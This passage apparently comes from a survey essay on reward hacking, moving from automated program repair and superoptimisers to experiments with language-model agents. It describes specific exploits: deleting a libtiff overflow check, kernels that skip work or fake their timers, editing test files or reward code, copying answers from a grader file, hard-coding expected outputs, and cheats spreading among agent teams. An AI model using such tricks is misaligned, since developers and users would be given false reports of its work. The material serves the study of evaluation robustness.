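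A model that has already read how to alter a test file doesn't need to discover the trick by trial and error, and some experimenters plant knowledge of a loophole to see whether a model will use it. Ordinary work also rewards some skills that a dangerous plan might need, such as writing software and persuading people. Qu's results suggest that reinforcement learning often fails to combine skills even when a model has mastered each one, but a capable planner might combine them without that training.

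These results fit Turner and Tadepalli's prediction that limited exploration would protect people only for a time. Developers may also have trouble telling when that protection has gone. Gemma produced no correct combinations in 9,600 attempts at Qu's 150 test problems, but training still taught it the skill from rare successes on other problems.

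## Audits of automatically generated programs

Programs are convenient for studying search because researchers can count the candidates, run them and check what they do. In *program synthesis*, a computer searches for a program that does a given job. In *automated program repair*, it starts from a program with a bug and searches for a change, or *patch*, that fixes it. Most of these searches use tests to evaluate candidates. Each test runs the program on a chosen input and checks the output. Passing the tests is only a proxy for correctness, because a program can pass them all and still be wrong on other inputs.

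### Searching every short program

Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes an exhaustive search for the shortest sequence of instructions that does the same job as a short piece of machine code. The search tries every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, stopping at the first match.

One of its targets was the signum function, which returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A standard compiler needed nine instructions for this, and clever programmers could manage six. The superoptimiser found a version with four. It relies on the *carry*, a single bit that the processor sets as a by-product of arithmetic:

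1. Double x. The carry becomes 1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise.
2. Set a second number, y, to minus the carry.
3. Negate the doubled x. The carry becomes 1 unless x was zero.
4. Double y and add the carry.

If x is −5, y becomes −1 and then −2 + 1 = −1. If x is 5, y becomes 0 and then 0 + 1 = 1.

The first version of Massalin's superoptimizer tried to prove that each candidate program matched the original by comparing logical formulas. It could check only about 40 programs a second, which limited it to programs of three instructions. The next version ran each candidate on test inputs instead. It checked 50,000 programs a second and found programs of 12 instructions in several hours. For the signum function, the test inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, then every whole number from −1024 to 1024. Massalin inspected the programs that passed and had yet to find a wrong one.

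The tests worked this well because the original program gave the right answer for any input, so Massalin could test as many inputs as necessary. Massalin's appendix includes a three-instruction program that returns 0 for zero and 1 for everything else. If the signum tests had left out negative numbers, this program would have passed. The search tries shorter programs first, so it would have stopped there, or at something even shorter, and never reached the correct program. An exhaustive search in this order is certain to return an incorrect program if one passes the tests and is shorter than any correct program.

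Granlund and Kenner (1992) used the same method to remove conditional jumps from compiled code in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*. Cox (2008) explains in *Superoptimizer* that passing the tests doesn't guarantee an exact match, but that a person can check such short programs. Another approach searches only through changes that preserve a program's meaning, so it doesn't need tests to reject wrong programs.

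### Repair by trial and error

Larger programs rarely come with a complete specification, so repair tools rely on the tests the developers wrote. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) describes GenProg, one of the best-known of these tools. GenProg finds the statements that run during a failing test and creates a population of random patches that change them. A patch can delete code or copy in code from elsewhere in the same program. GenProg scores each patch by the tests it passes, giving some tests more weight than others. It then keeps, combines and mutates the better patches until one passes every test or time runs out.

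In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs, at about $8 each. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues audited those patches and the ones from two similar tools. They called a patch *plausible* if the program gave the right output on every test input, and *correct* if it really fixed the defect.

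| Tool | Defects tried | Reported as fixed | Plausible patch | Correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

Most of the reported fixes failed even on the test inputs, because the software that ran the tests was faulty. For libtiff, a library that handles image files, most test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error and didn't check the image. For the programming language PHP, the test script was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch could pass by crashing the test script. This had the same effect as tampering with the test, although GenProg was only making random edits.

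Of GenProg's 414 patches, 110 were plausible and five were correct. Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion or an early exit. Qi and colleagues therefore built Kali, a tool that can only remove behaviour. It deletes code, makes a function return early, or forces a condition to be always true or always false. As the table shows, Kali did at least as well as the three more elaborate tools.

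### A patch that removes a security check

One of the libtiff defects shows how a deletion can pass. A program that opens an image must calculate how much memory to reserve. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers wrap round to zero at about 4.3 billion, so the calculated size of a 65,536 by 65,536 image, at one byte per pixel, is zero. An attacker can use a file like this to make the program write outside the memory it reserved and run the attacker's code.

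libtiff had a check against this kind of overflow, but a coding mistake made the check go off when it shouldn't. One test triggered the mistake. No test contained a real overflow, so none depended on the check working. A developer would correct the check, and the failing test would pass. Deleting the check also makes that test pass, and the test suite can't tell the two patches apart.

The automatically generated patches deleted a check, which brought back a known vulnerability that would let a remote attacker run code on the user's computer. GenProg copies whole statements and can't rewrite a condition, so it probably couldn't have produced the correct check.

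### Why the searches returned deletions

Qi and colleagues checked whether better tests would help GenProg find correct patches. They repaired the testing software, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again on the defects it had patched wrongly. It found 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests to catch those, it found no patches.

One explanation is that the correct patches weren't among the candidates. The search space of a later repair tool, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg's contained only three of those patches. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) concludes that GenProg and the two similar tools may never fix the other defects, however long they run.

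The score also did little to guide the search. Most of the defects caused only one test to fail, so a partial fix usually scored no better than no patch. RSRepair, which tries patches at random, reportedly found patches in fewer tries than GenProg.

Kali's results give a rough idea of how common the bad patches are. Kali found at least one patch that passed the tests for 27 of the 105 defects, and it had fewer than 1,700 candidates for each of those 27. Someone picking at random from the candidates for one of these defects would therefore need at most about 1,700 tries on average to find a patch that passed. Kali found correct patches for only three defects, where removing or bypassing code happened to be the right fix.

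### Fitting the tests and missing the job

The large C programs had patchy tests, so Smith and colleagues ran a more controlled study with 998 faulty versions of six short programs. University students had written these for assignments such as finding the median of three numbers. Each assignment had two sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and a program generated most of the other to exercise every branch of a model solution. The researchers gave the repair tools one set and used the other to check the repaired programs.

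A patch *overfits* if it passes the tests used in the search but fails others. The median GenProg patch passed all of the instructor's tests used in the search but only 75% of the hidden ones. Random search, tested as TrpAutoRepair (an earlier name for RSRepair), had the same median. It found a patch that passed the visible tests in 31.1% of runs, compared with 25.9% for GenProg, though GenProg patched slightly more of the programs overall.

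When a program already passed most of its visible tests, both tools were more likely to break behaviour those tests didn't check than to repair it. The tools produced better patches when they used more of the instructor's tests. When they used the automatically generated tests instead, their patches did much worse on the instructor's tests, so tests that run every line of a program can still fail to specify what it should do. The students overfitted about as badly as the tools, even though they could see only how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, not the tests themselves.

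### Language models as the source of edits

GenProg makes random edits. A language model trained on human code proposes far more sensible edits, and an evolutionary search can build on the best of them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, works this way. It found a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. Like Massalin's programs, the method can be checked completely, because anyone can expand the formulas and compare every term with the right answer.

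In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to speed up *GPU kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic for neural networks on graphics chips. The system searched for faster kernels and counted a kernel as correct if its output matched that of a reference program. Sakana reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined the kernels and found that some were bogus. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a statement in which the company admitted that its system had found a memory exploit that avoided the correctness check in a number of cases.

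The tasks came from KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing problems. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a memory exploit in which the kernel does nothing, but the evaluator reads its output from memory that still holds an earlier answer. In other cases the model writes a new kernel and never calls it.

Later that year, Sakana researchers ran a new evolutionary search on 200 KernelBench tasks. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times after the researchers excluded nearly 90 flawed tasks. In their improved set-up, the search for each kernel took under two hours on four graphics chips and cost about $5 in model fees.

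Not all of that fall came from cheating, as two of their examples show. One kernel correctly multiplied by a diagonal matrix 51 times faster than the reference, but the reference was so wasteful that almost any sensible program would have beaten it. Another kernel ran 124 times faster on a task whose last steps include a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Each list in this task had only one number, so its share was always 1 and the earlier calculations didn't affect the result. The kernel's code contains the full calculation but never uses it, and returns a constant instead. The constant is technically correct, so the fault is in the design of the task.

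The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, used evolutionary search to improve a coding agent that rewrites its own program. Some versions falsely reported running tests. When the researchers rewarded agents for avoiding such false reports, one version removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect them. This was clearly tampering, though the scoring was part of the same experiment.

### The audits of 2026

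By 2026 researchers were checking generated kernels much more systematically. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading language models five tries at each problem. One problem was to write a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard tests used only numbers between 0 and 1, which a ReLU leaves unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged if the input had the same dimensions as the test's, and ran a proper ReLU otherwise. This kernel scored a 374-fold speed-up.

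The researchers added tests with larger, smaller and negative numbers, which alone changed the results on 11.6% of problems, although some of those failures were numerical errors rather than shortcuts. The best model's average fell from 1.43 times the reference speed to 0.88, but most of that drop came from switching on a standard hardware feature in the reference program. An audit by two language models and a manual check found four exploits among 453 kernels that still beat the reference. All four stopped working after the researchers removed the test inputs from the prompt and had the models write the kernels again.

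Agents that can try, measure and revise have more opportunity to find exploits. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 agent submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common exploit, in 259 kernels, was to calculate at lower precision than the task required. Another 134 replaced the timing functions with ones that reported shorter running times, and 100 hid work where the timer didn't record it. Checks during the run and a language model reading the code caught these exploits. The 14.5% rate is a minimum because it excludes any exploits that both missed.

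*Omokage* (2026) caught two exploits because the programs ran faster than its estimated speed limit. One task was to find the shortest routes through a network whose links had random lengths. So many links had length zero that every shortest route did too. Four models exploited this and beat the limit by 24 to 78 times. In the other task, five models used a shortcut that works well only on matrices like those in the test. The benchmark's designers switched to measured internet delays and a general matrix, then reran all the agents. Only one solution still exceeded the limit, by using lower precision. The better inputs didn't ensure that programs were correct, and a further check reproduced 56 bugs across 67 solutions that passed.

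The highest figures come from *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examined six programs that judge kernels. Of the kernels that each program accepted and the audit could decide on, between 51.7% and 66.9% failed the audit, depending on the program. These figures don't measure how often models produce bad kernels, because the 716 kernels included some that the researchers had built as controls, and a kernel could fail for calling a forbidden library even if its answers were right.

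Li and colleagues also compared the existing judges with the audit's stricter standard on a fixed set of 232 tasks. The existing judges accepted a kernel for 40.1% to 90.5% of tasks, and 15.1% to 40.5% of the kernels they chose were unsafe. The audit's standard accepted at most two unsafe kernels, but it accepted a kernel for only 62 tasks (26.7%). As with GenProg, stricter checking mostly left tasks without a solution.

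Only one of these studies measures how exploitation changes with more search. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* gives agents a public set of tasks to optimise and checks the results on a hidden set. The share of runs that had improved on the public tasks but not on the hidden ones was 26.4% after 10 steps and 57.8% after 100. This measure counts ordinary overfitting as reward hacking, so the increase doesn't show that agents were finding stranger tricks. Asking agents to criticise their own work cut the rate by 17 to 19 percentage points in some kernel experiments, but it didn't reliably help on a second benchmark and sometimes made things worse.

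### How little search the exploits needed

The superoptimiser searched its space far more thoroughly than GenProg did, yet its programs were right and GenProg's were mostly wrong, because of differences in the tests. When tests are weak, wrong programs that pass them can greatly outnumber correct ones, so even a weak search can return a wrong program. The repair tools needed only random edits. The ReLU exploit took at most five samples, because the model's prompt included the test inputs and the model had already learned that a ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. These cases don't support the idea that weak searches are safe.

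The audits also give little support to the idea that search tends towards elaborate schemes. Nearly all the wrong programs were simpler than the right ones. They deleted a line, returned a constant or skipped the work. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) found six kinds of hack during reinforcement learning, all of this sort, such as wrapping the standard library's answer in a kernel that does nothing. The most extreme programs tampered with their own timing, much as coding agents sometimes change the tests they have to pass. The timer ran in the same process as the kernel, so the programs could reach it with a line or two of code.

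None of the audits reports a program that went outside its task, even as far as the evolved radio did. This is weak evidence of what such searches could do, because the auditors were looking for false scores and nothing outside the test machine would have made a kernel faster. As with the fusion reactor, even a simple exploit could have done serious damage. If a developer had accepted the libtiff patch, the missing check could have exposed every computer that used the library.

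## Controlled experiments on language models and loopholes

Unlike GenProg, which makes random edits, a language model has learned from human writing about software, some of which explains how to fool a test. When the model exploits a loophole, it may have discovered the trick by trial and error during training or learned it from that writing.

A model can take far longer to discover an exploit than to recall one it already knows. If training samples 256 answers at each step, an exploit that the model proposes once in a million answers will take about 4,000 steps to appear, while one that it proposes once in a hundred will appear two or three times in the first step. Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning can produce answers that the base model would never write, however often it was sampled, but either way prior knowledge can supply the first successes that training needs.

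### A number game with an editable test

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small experiment that let them trace where an exploit came from. The model must combine some numbers to reach a target, using each number once. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, it could answer 3 × 5 + 7. It receives one file with the problem and a blank for the answer, and another with a program that checks the answer. It can edit both files.

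The training reward depends mainly on whether the check passes. The researchers keep a copy of the original problem and separately work out whether the answer is right. If the check passes but the answer is wrong, they count the attempt as cheating. The check can pass a wrong answer only if the model has edited something, so all cheating counted this way is tampering, the second of the four grades.

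Eight models went straight into reinforcement learning. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the arithmetic.

The researchers then took models that hadn't cheated and began by fine-tuning them on worked answers from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. Like many developers, the researchers kept every answer that passed the check. That left 15,599 examples, about 1.2% of which were cheats.

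The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning. Within a few hundred steps, two of the larger ones were cheating most of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended at 96.3%. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning this model, it hardly cheated at any point in the same training, and it solved more problems than under any other remedy they tried. This is strong evidence that the exploit came from the examples. The examples weren't always enough, though, since Llama-3.1-8B received them too and did not learn to cheat.

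Models that learned to cheat by different methods used different exploits. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen examples of cheating, altered the test in nearly every case. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, left the test unchanged and changed the problem to one it could solve. A model can therefore find an exploit through reinforcement learning without seeing a demonstration. This exploit was easy to find, though, because both files were in the prompt and the model's task was to edit one of them.

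After training on the number game, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also cheated more often on ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share in which it cheated rose from 4% to 41%. It usually copied the expected answers into its program, which is a different exploit from the one it had used in the game. An AI monitor judged which solutions involved cheating, and it agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers, so the exact figures are less reliable than those for the number game.

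### Why one loophole gets found before another

A more direct measurement of discovery comes from Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They trained a small model to answer mathematics questions, with a second language model as the judge. Some judges accept certain worthless answers that contain no mathematics at all. Lyu and colleagues sorted these into 14 patterns and gave each one an *exposure*:

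exposure = N × p × a

N is the number of answers sampled at each training step (256 here), p is the share of the model's answers that follow the pattern, and a is the share of those that the judge accepts. Their product is the expected number of rewards for the pattern per step at the start of training.

Before any tampering with its training data, the model produced one of the 14 patterns in 19 of 174,760 answers. Even if a judge accepted all of them, the patterns together would collect fewer than 0.03 rewards per step. No exploit took hold in three 300-step training runs from unseeded models. In runs where one did, the pattern had always collected at least 234 rewards first, which would take about 8,000 steps at 0.03 rewards per step unless the rate rose during training. The loopholes existed and would have been rewarded, but the search was too small to reach them from the model's usual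 behavior.

The researchers then planted each pattern in 0.3% to 4% of the fine-tuning examples. An exploit took hold in 12 of the 21 main runs that used hard problems and planted patterns. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in only six. Training led first to a pattern that was both common and well rewarded, whereas an exhaustive search would have selected the one with the highest expected reward. In a few runs, a better-rewarded pattern later replaced the first, which could happen only if the model was still producing the new one.

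No exploit took hold on easy problems. The training used GRPO, which makes a reward worth more when few other answers in the group earn one. In a group of eight, if a share q of the answers earn a reward, each of those answers receives a boost of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

If only one answer in eight succeeds, its boost is about 2.5, compared with about 0.5 for each success when six succeed. On hard problems, an accepted exploit is often the only success in its group, so training reinforces it strongly. This supports the earlier suspicion that hard tasks make reward hacking more likely.

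Exposure predicts which loophole comes first under a fixed training method, but it predicts timing less well when the method changes. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, and records when at least half of a model's answers were exploits. Models that cheated more at the start sometimes took longer to reach that point. Sampling more answers per problem could make them reach it sooner, as expected if the search must first find something rare. Training on the problems in one of four promising orders, chosen with a simulator, delayed that point by 97% on average compared with four standard orders.

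A model can also know of a trick before it can carry it out. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, small models began trying to rewrite their tests without being prompted to, but their first attempts failed. They went back to solving the tasks legitimately for a while before they managed to rewrite the tests. The idea probably came from what the models already knew, and they learned to carry it out through trial and error.

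### Experiments that supply the knowledge

In some well-known experiments, researchers deliberately gave the model a head start. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) trained an assistant on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly sophisticated ways. Early tasks rewarded flattery, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave the model access to the code that calculated its reward, a situation it had never encountered in training.

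The model altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of these it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never altered its reward in 100,000 trials. The study is historically important because it showed that mild gaming can generalise to tampering that nobody had rewarded. A rate of 0.14% is very low for a single attempt, but a search that drew a thousand samples would have about a 75% chance of including at least one case. If training rewarded the tampering, it could then become common.

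MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, supplied the knowledge more directly by telling a model about ways to defeat the tests in some coding tasks. They did this either in its instructions or through artificial documents added to its training data. They then trained it on tasks where those methods worked, and it learned to use them. This design suits a study of what happens after a model learns to cheat, but it can't show that reinforcement learning would have discovered the methods unaided, or how long that would have taken. People who cite the experiment as a case of search finding an exploit leave out that the model was told about the methods first, which shortened the search.

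In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach with four open models and three known exploits. They trained each model for 500 steps on hard programming problems. A weak evaluator provided the reward, and they used a strict one that blocked all three exploits only for checking. All four models learned to cheat, whether they had seen the exploits in their instructions or in documents. Instructions that forbade cheating delayed it and made it less common but didn't prevent it.

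The two Qwen models also learned to write the expected answers directly into their programs, which wasn't one of the three planted exploits. So models given knowledge of some exploits can still discover others, at least ones this simple.

### Gaming a score with no task training

A model can also search while it works, by looking around and reacting to what it finds. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) uses the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of tiny games from 2017 that includes the tomato agent with a bucket over its head. In each game, the agent sees one reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers want. Çağatan and Zhao turned the games into text and gave them to four language models. They did not train the models on the games or state the goal.

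In the tomato game, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the visible reward and 3.4 on the hidden score. In a boat race, it stepped back and forth over one reward tile and stopped going around the course. In another game, a shortcut carried a penalty only when a supervisor was present, and all four models took it whether or not the supervisor was there.

Some of these results are hard to interpret because the agents weren't told the goal. An agent that hasn't been told it is in a race isn't cheating when it fails to finish. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22. They conclude that unclear instructions weren't the main problem, because a different model had scored 48 without being told the goal. But stating the goal closed more than half the gap between the two models. Good scores could also be accidental. One model did very well on a test of whether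 it would accept being switched off, because it misidentified the off-switch as an object to collect and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning on four smaller models, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Before training, these models played badly by both measures, and the gap between the measures appeared only after training on the visible reward. In the boat race, the models settled into the back-and-forth loop and received a visible reward of about 22. The model that completed laps without training had received 24, so the loop didn't bring a higher visible reward than racing properly. The loop was the first thing that worked, and the models repeated it before they had ever tried a full lap. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed similar behavior in the supervisor game but didn't prevent it, and a longer memory of past moves didn't help.

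Realistic office-style tasks give models more shortcuts to find. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as searching logs and speeding up programs, which can always be solved honestly but also offer shortcuts. In one run, OpenAI's o3 listed the files in its workspace, noticed one that the grader had left there, and copied the answers from it. This took two actions, while the honest method took about eight. The model can't have known about the file beforehand, so it discovered the shortcut during the run, but it only had to look in a folder to find it.

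The most quoted result comes from a comparison of two models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which learned its behaviour mostly from examples, took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, took them in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it appeared in all four kinds of task.

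Because the two models share a base, comparing them can show that later training makes a large difference, but not that reinforcement learning caused it. DeepSeek-V3 was also trained extensively on good examples, a step R1-Zero skipped. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to exploit, or the examples may have taught V3 not to, and either would produce these figures. Testing on four kinds of task doesn't settle this, because it is still one pair of models. Thaman treats the comparison as observational and points to similar contrasts at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, where the models most shaped by reinforcement learning also took more shortcuts. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, for which reinforcement learning was one part of a broader programme, took none on the standard tasks.

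Thaman also made the honest work harder while leaving the shortcuts unchanged. The median successful honest solution took 23 actions, up from 12. All 13 models took shortcuts more often. R1-Zero's rate rose to 22.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from zero to 1.8%, although a rise that small in a single model could be chance.

### One discovery, many searchers

So far each model has had to find or recall an exploit by itself, but agents in a team can read one another's results. Suppose an agent has a one in a thousand chance of finding an exploit on each attempt. A lone agent will need about a thousand attempts on average. If 256 agents make one attempt each, there is a 23% chance that at least one finds it, and after ten rounds the chance is 92%. If the agents share a record of their work, they can all use the exploit as soon as one of them finds it.

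Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests it could see expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade tricks to pass it and invited agents to stop and report the problem.

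Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the shared record was empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

In the following rounds, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some problems may lead all agents to cheat more often, which would inflate this difference. Vaid therefore also inserted cheats into records while keeping the rest of each record the same. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the model he used most, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1.

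Learning that cheating is allowed seems to matter more here than learning how to cheat. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no label raised the number who cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60, a much smaller effect than the sentence about acceptance had in another experiment. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code instead of copying what it had seen. These models already knew how to make a program give a particular answer to a particular test, and most of them had held back because of the rule rather than a lack of ideas.

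Seeing the method still has some effect, because some agents used a cheat even after seeing it labelled as rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated.

The spread of cheating also had limits. Vaid planted one persistent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. With no labels and no warnings, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept the share at 12%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

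Hu and colleagues showed models programs written by other agents that had learned to cheat in training. After seeing ten such programs written for other tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 used one of the exploits in 84.9% of the programs it wrote. Most of the open models almost never did, which may reflect a lack of skill as much as good conduct. The exploits also spread through written plans when a cheating agent wrote the plan and another model wrote the code.

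The teaching agents needed both planted documents and reinforcement learning to spread the exploits. Agents with only one spread almost none. This is consistent with the idea that 500 steps of training would not have found these exploits unaided, but the comparison measured how well the exploits spread, not whether training had found them.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when an exploit survives after the original cheat has left. Suppose each agent reads k passing programs from the previous round, and a small fraction x of those are cheats. The chance of seeing one cheat is about kx. Let θ be the chance that an agent who sees one then produces a cheat, and u the chance that an agent who sees none writes a program that passes. The fraction of cheats among the next round's passing programs is then about kxθ/u, so each round multiplies the fraction by

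R = kθ/u

The exploit spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. With five programs to read and θ at 10%, R is 0.63 when agents can solve 80% of the problems, but 1.25 when they can solve only 40%. R is lower on easier problems because legitimate programs displace those that use the exploit. One exploit did become more common on the hard problems as it passed along a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, and the comments justifying it became more persuasive.

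### Why the rates should not be pooled

The headline figures from these studies answer different questions.

| Experiment | What counts as an exploit | Counted out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues, number game | Passing the editable check with a wrong answer | All answers | 96.3% |
| Khalifa and colleagues, programming | Cheating, as judged by an AI monitor | Only programs that pass the visible tests | 41% |
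| Thaman, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Any shortcut in the logs, even if the result is right | Separately scored steps or chains of steps | 13.9% |
| Vaid, live teams | Breaking the rules to pass a faulty test | Agents who saw an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Hu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | Using a known exploit that fools the weak evaluator only | Programs written after reading ten from a cheating agent | 84.9% |

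An average of these results wouldn't describe any situation that anyone has tested. In Vaid's experiments no honest program could pass, while Thaman's tasks always had an honest solution. Khalifa and colleagues trained their models on the exploitable task, and Vaid didn't train his at all. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) decline to combine results like these into one figure, and they avoid comparing numbers when a difference in method changes what the numbers measure.

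The ranking of models depends on the set-up. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and every OpenAI model he tested cheated much more after seeing a cheat accepted. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 was among the most likely to copy an exploit, and GPT-5.5 almost never copied one at first. When GPT-5.5 could see why its program had failed and try again, its rate of copying on those failed tasks rose to about 25%. Comparisons within an experiment, where only one thing changes, are much more informative than the rates themselves.

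### Knowledge of exploits and reluctance to use them

The experiments suggest that most of these exploits required very little discovery. When researchers or a teacher model supplied the idea, training amplified it within a few hundred steps. Otherwise, the models found obvious exploits, such as an editable file or a reward tile beside the starting point, and missed those that required actions they rarely took. A weak search therefore offers poor protection against any trick that people have already written about. Deng and colleagues add that designers can't expect to close every loophole in advance, and cite a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

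The same human text, and the training that follows it, also gives models reasons not to cheat. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that would be accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it had understood the problem and chose the honest response. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also distinguishes knowing about a loophole from using it. In three families of models, the versions trained to follow instructions scored higher than their base models on a measure of how well they reasoned about the evaluator and its weaknesses, but their safety training could partly stop them from exploiting those weaknesses. Sims's blind evolutionary search had no comparable influence to count against creatures that scored well by falling over.

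This restraint is part of the model's starting distribution, so optimisation can erode it. Hu and colleagues' models learned to cheat against explicit instructions once training rewarded cheating. In other experiments, a harder task or a single sentence about acceptance weakened the restraint without any training. How long restraint lasts under heavy training probably depends on how often the model breaks it at the start, since training can't reinforce a violation that never occurs.

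A model can recall published, working methods for defeating a software test and try one in seconds. Recall helps much less with a catastrophic plan, because people have published stories and speculation about taking over the world but no method shown to work. The models in these studies used only scoring exploits and tampering, and the tasks mostly confined them to a few files or a small grid.

One result suggests that training a model to cheat can lead to behaviour worse than the cheating. According to Khalifa and colleagues, the models that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained to cheat on coding tasks later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings. Nobody rewarded the sabotage, so no search selected it. It seems to have come from what the models had learned about cheating in general. Even if search can't reach harmful plans because their early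 steps earn no reward, harmful behaviour could still arise in this way.

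## Records of AI agents in tests and use

Developers and outside testers also record what AI agents do on tasks not designed to study loopholes. Many of these agents work for hours with their own computers, and some have reached the internet, so they can do far more than an agent confined to a few files or a small grid.

### How often agents cheat

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, describes a good deal of cheating in early 2025. Models from several developers exploited bugs in scoring code or interfered with a task's set-up to get impossibly high scores. The rate of cheating depended heavily on the type of task. OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, but in only 0.7% on HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. METR thought one reason might be that o3 could see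 the whole scoring program in RE-Bench.

When METR asked the models about this kind of cheating, they disavowed it, so ignorance of what users wanted doesn't explain it. Asking for honest work didn't reliably reduce the cheating. For one task, MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists a cheating rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% with a prompt that asked for only the methods the designer probably intended.

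Cheating then seems to have become more common until the middle of 2026. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares 44 versions of AI models. Before July 2026, later versions cheated more, and the newest GPT, Gemini and Kimi models cheated in 95% to 100% of episodes. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on its cybersecurity tests of five leading models. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it.

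The rates in the 44-version comparison fell in several model families at about the same time, starting in July. Developers may have changed how they train against reward hacking, but the researchers picked out July only after seeing the data, so the pattern still needs confirmation from later releases.

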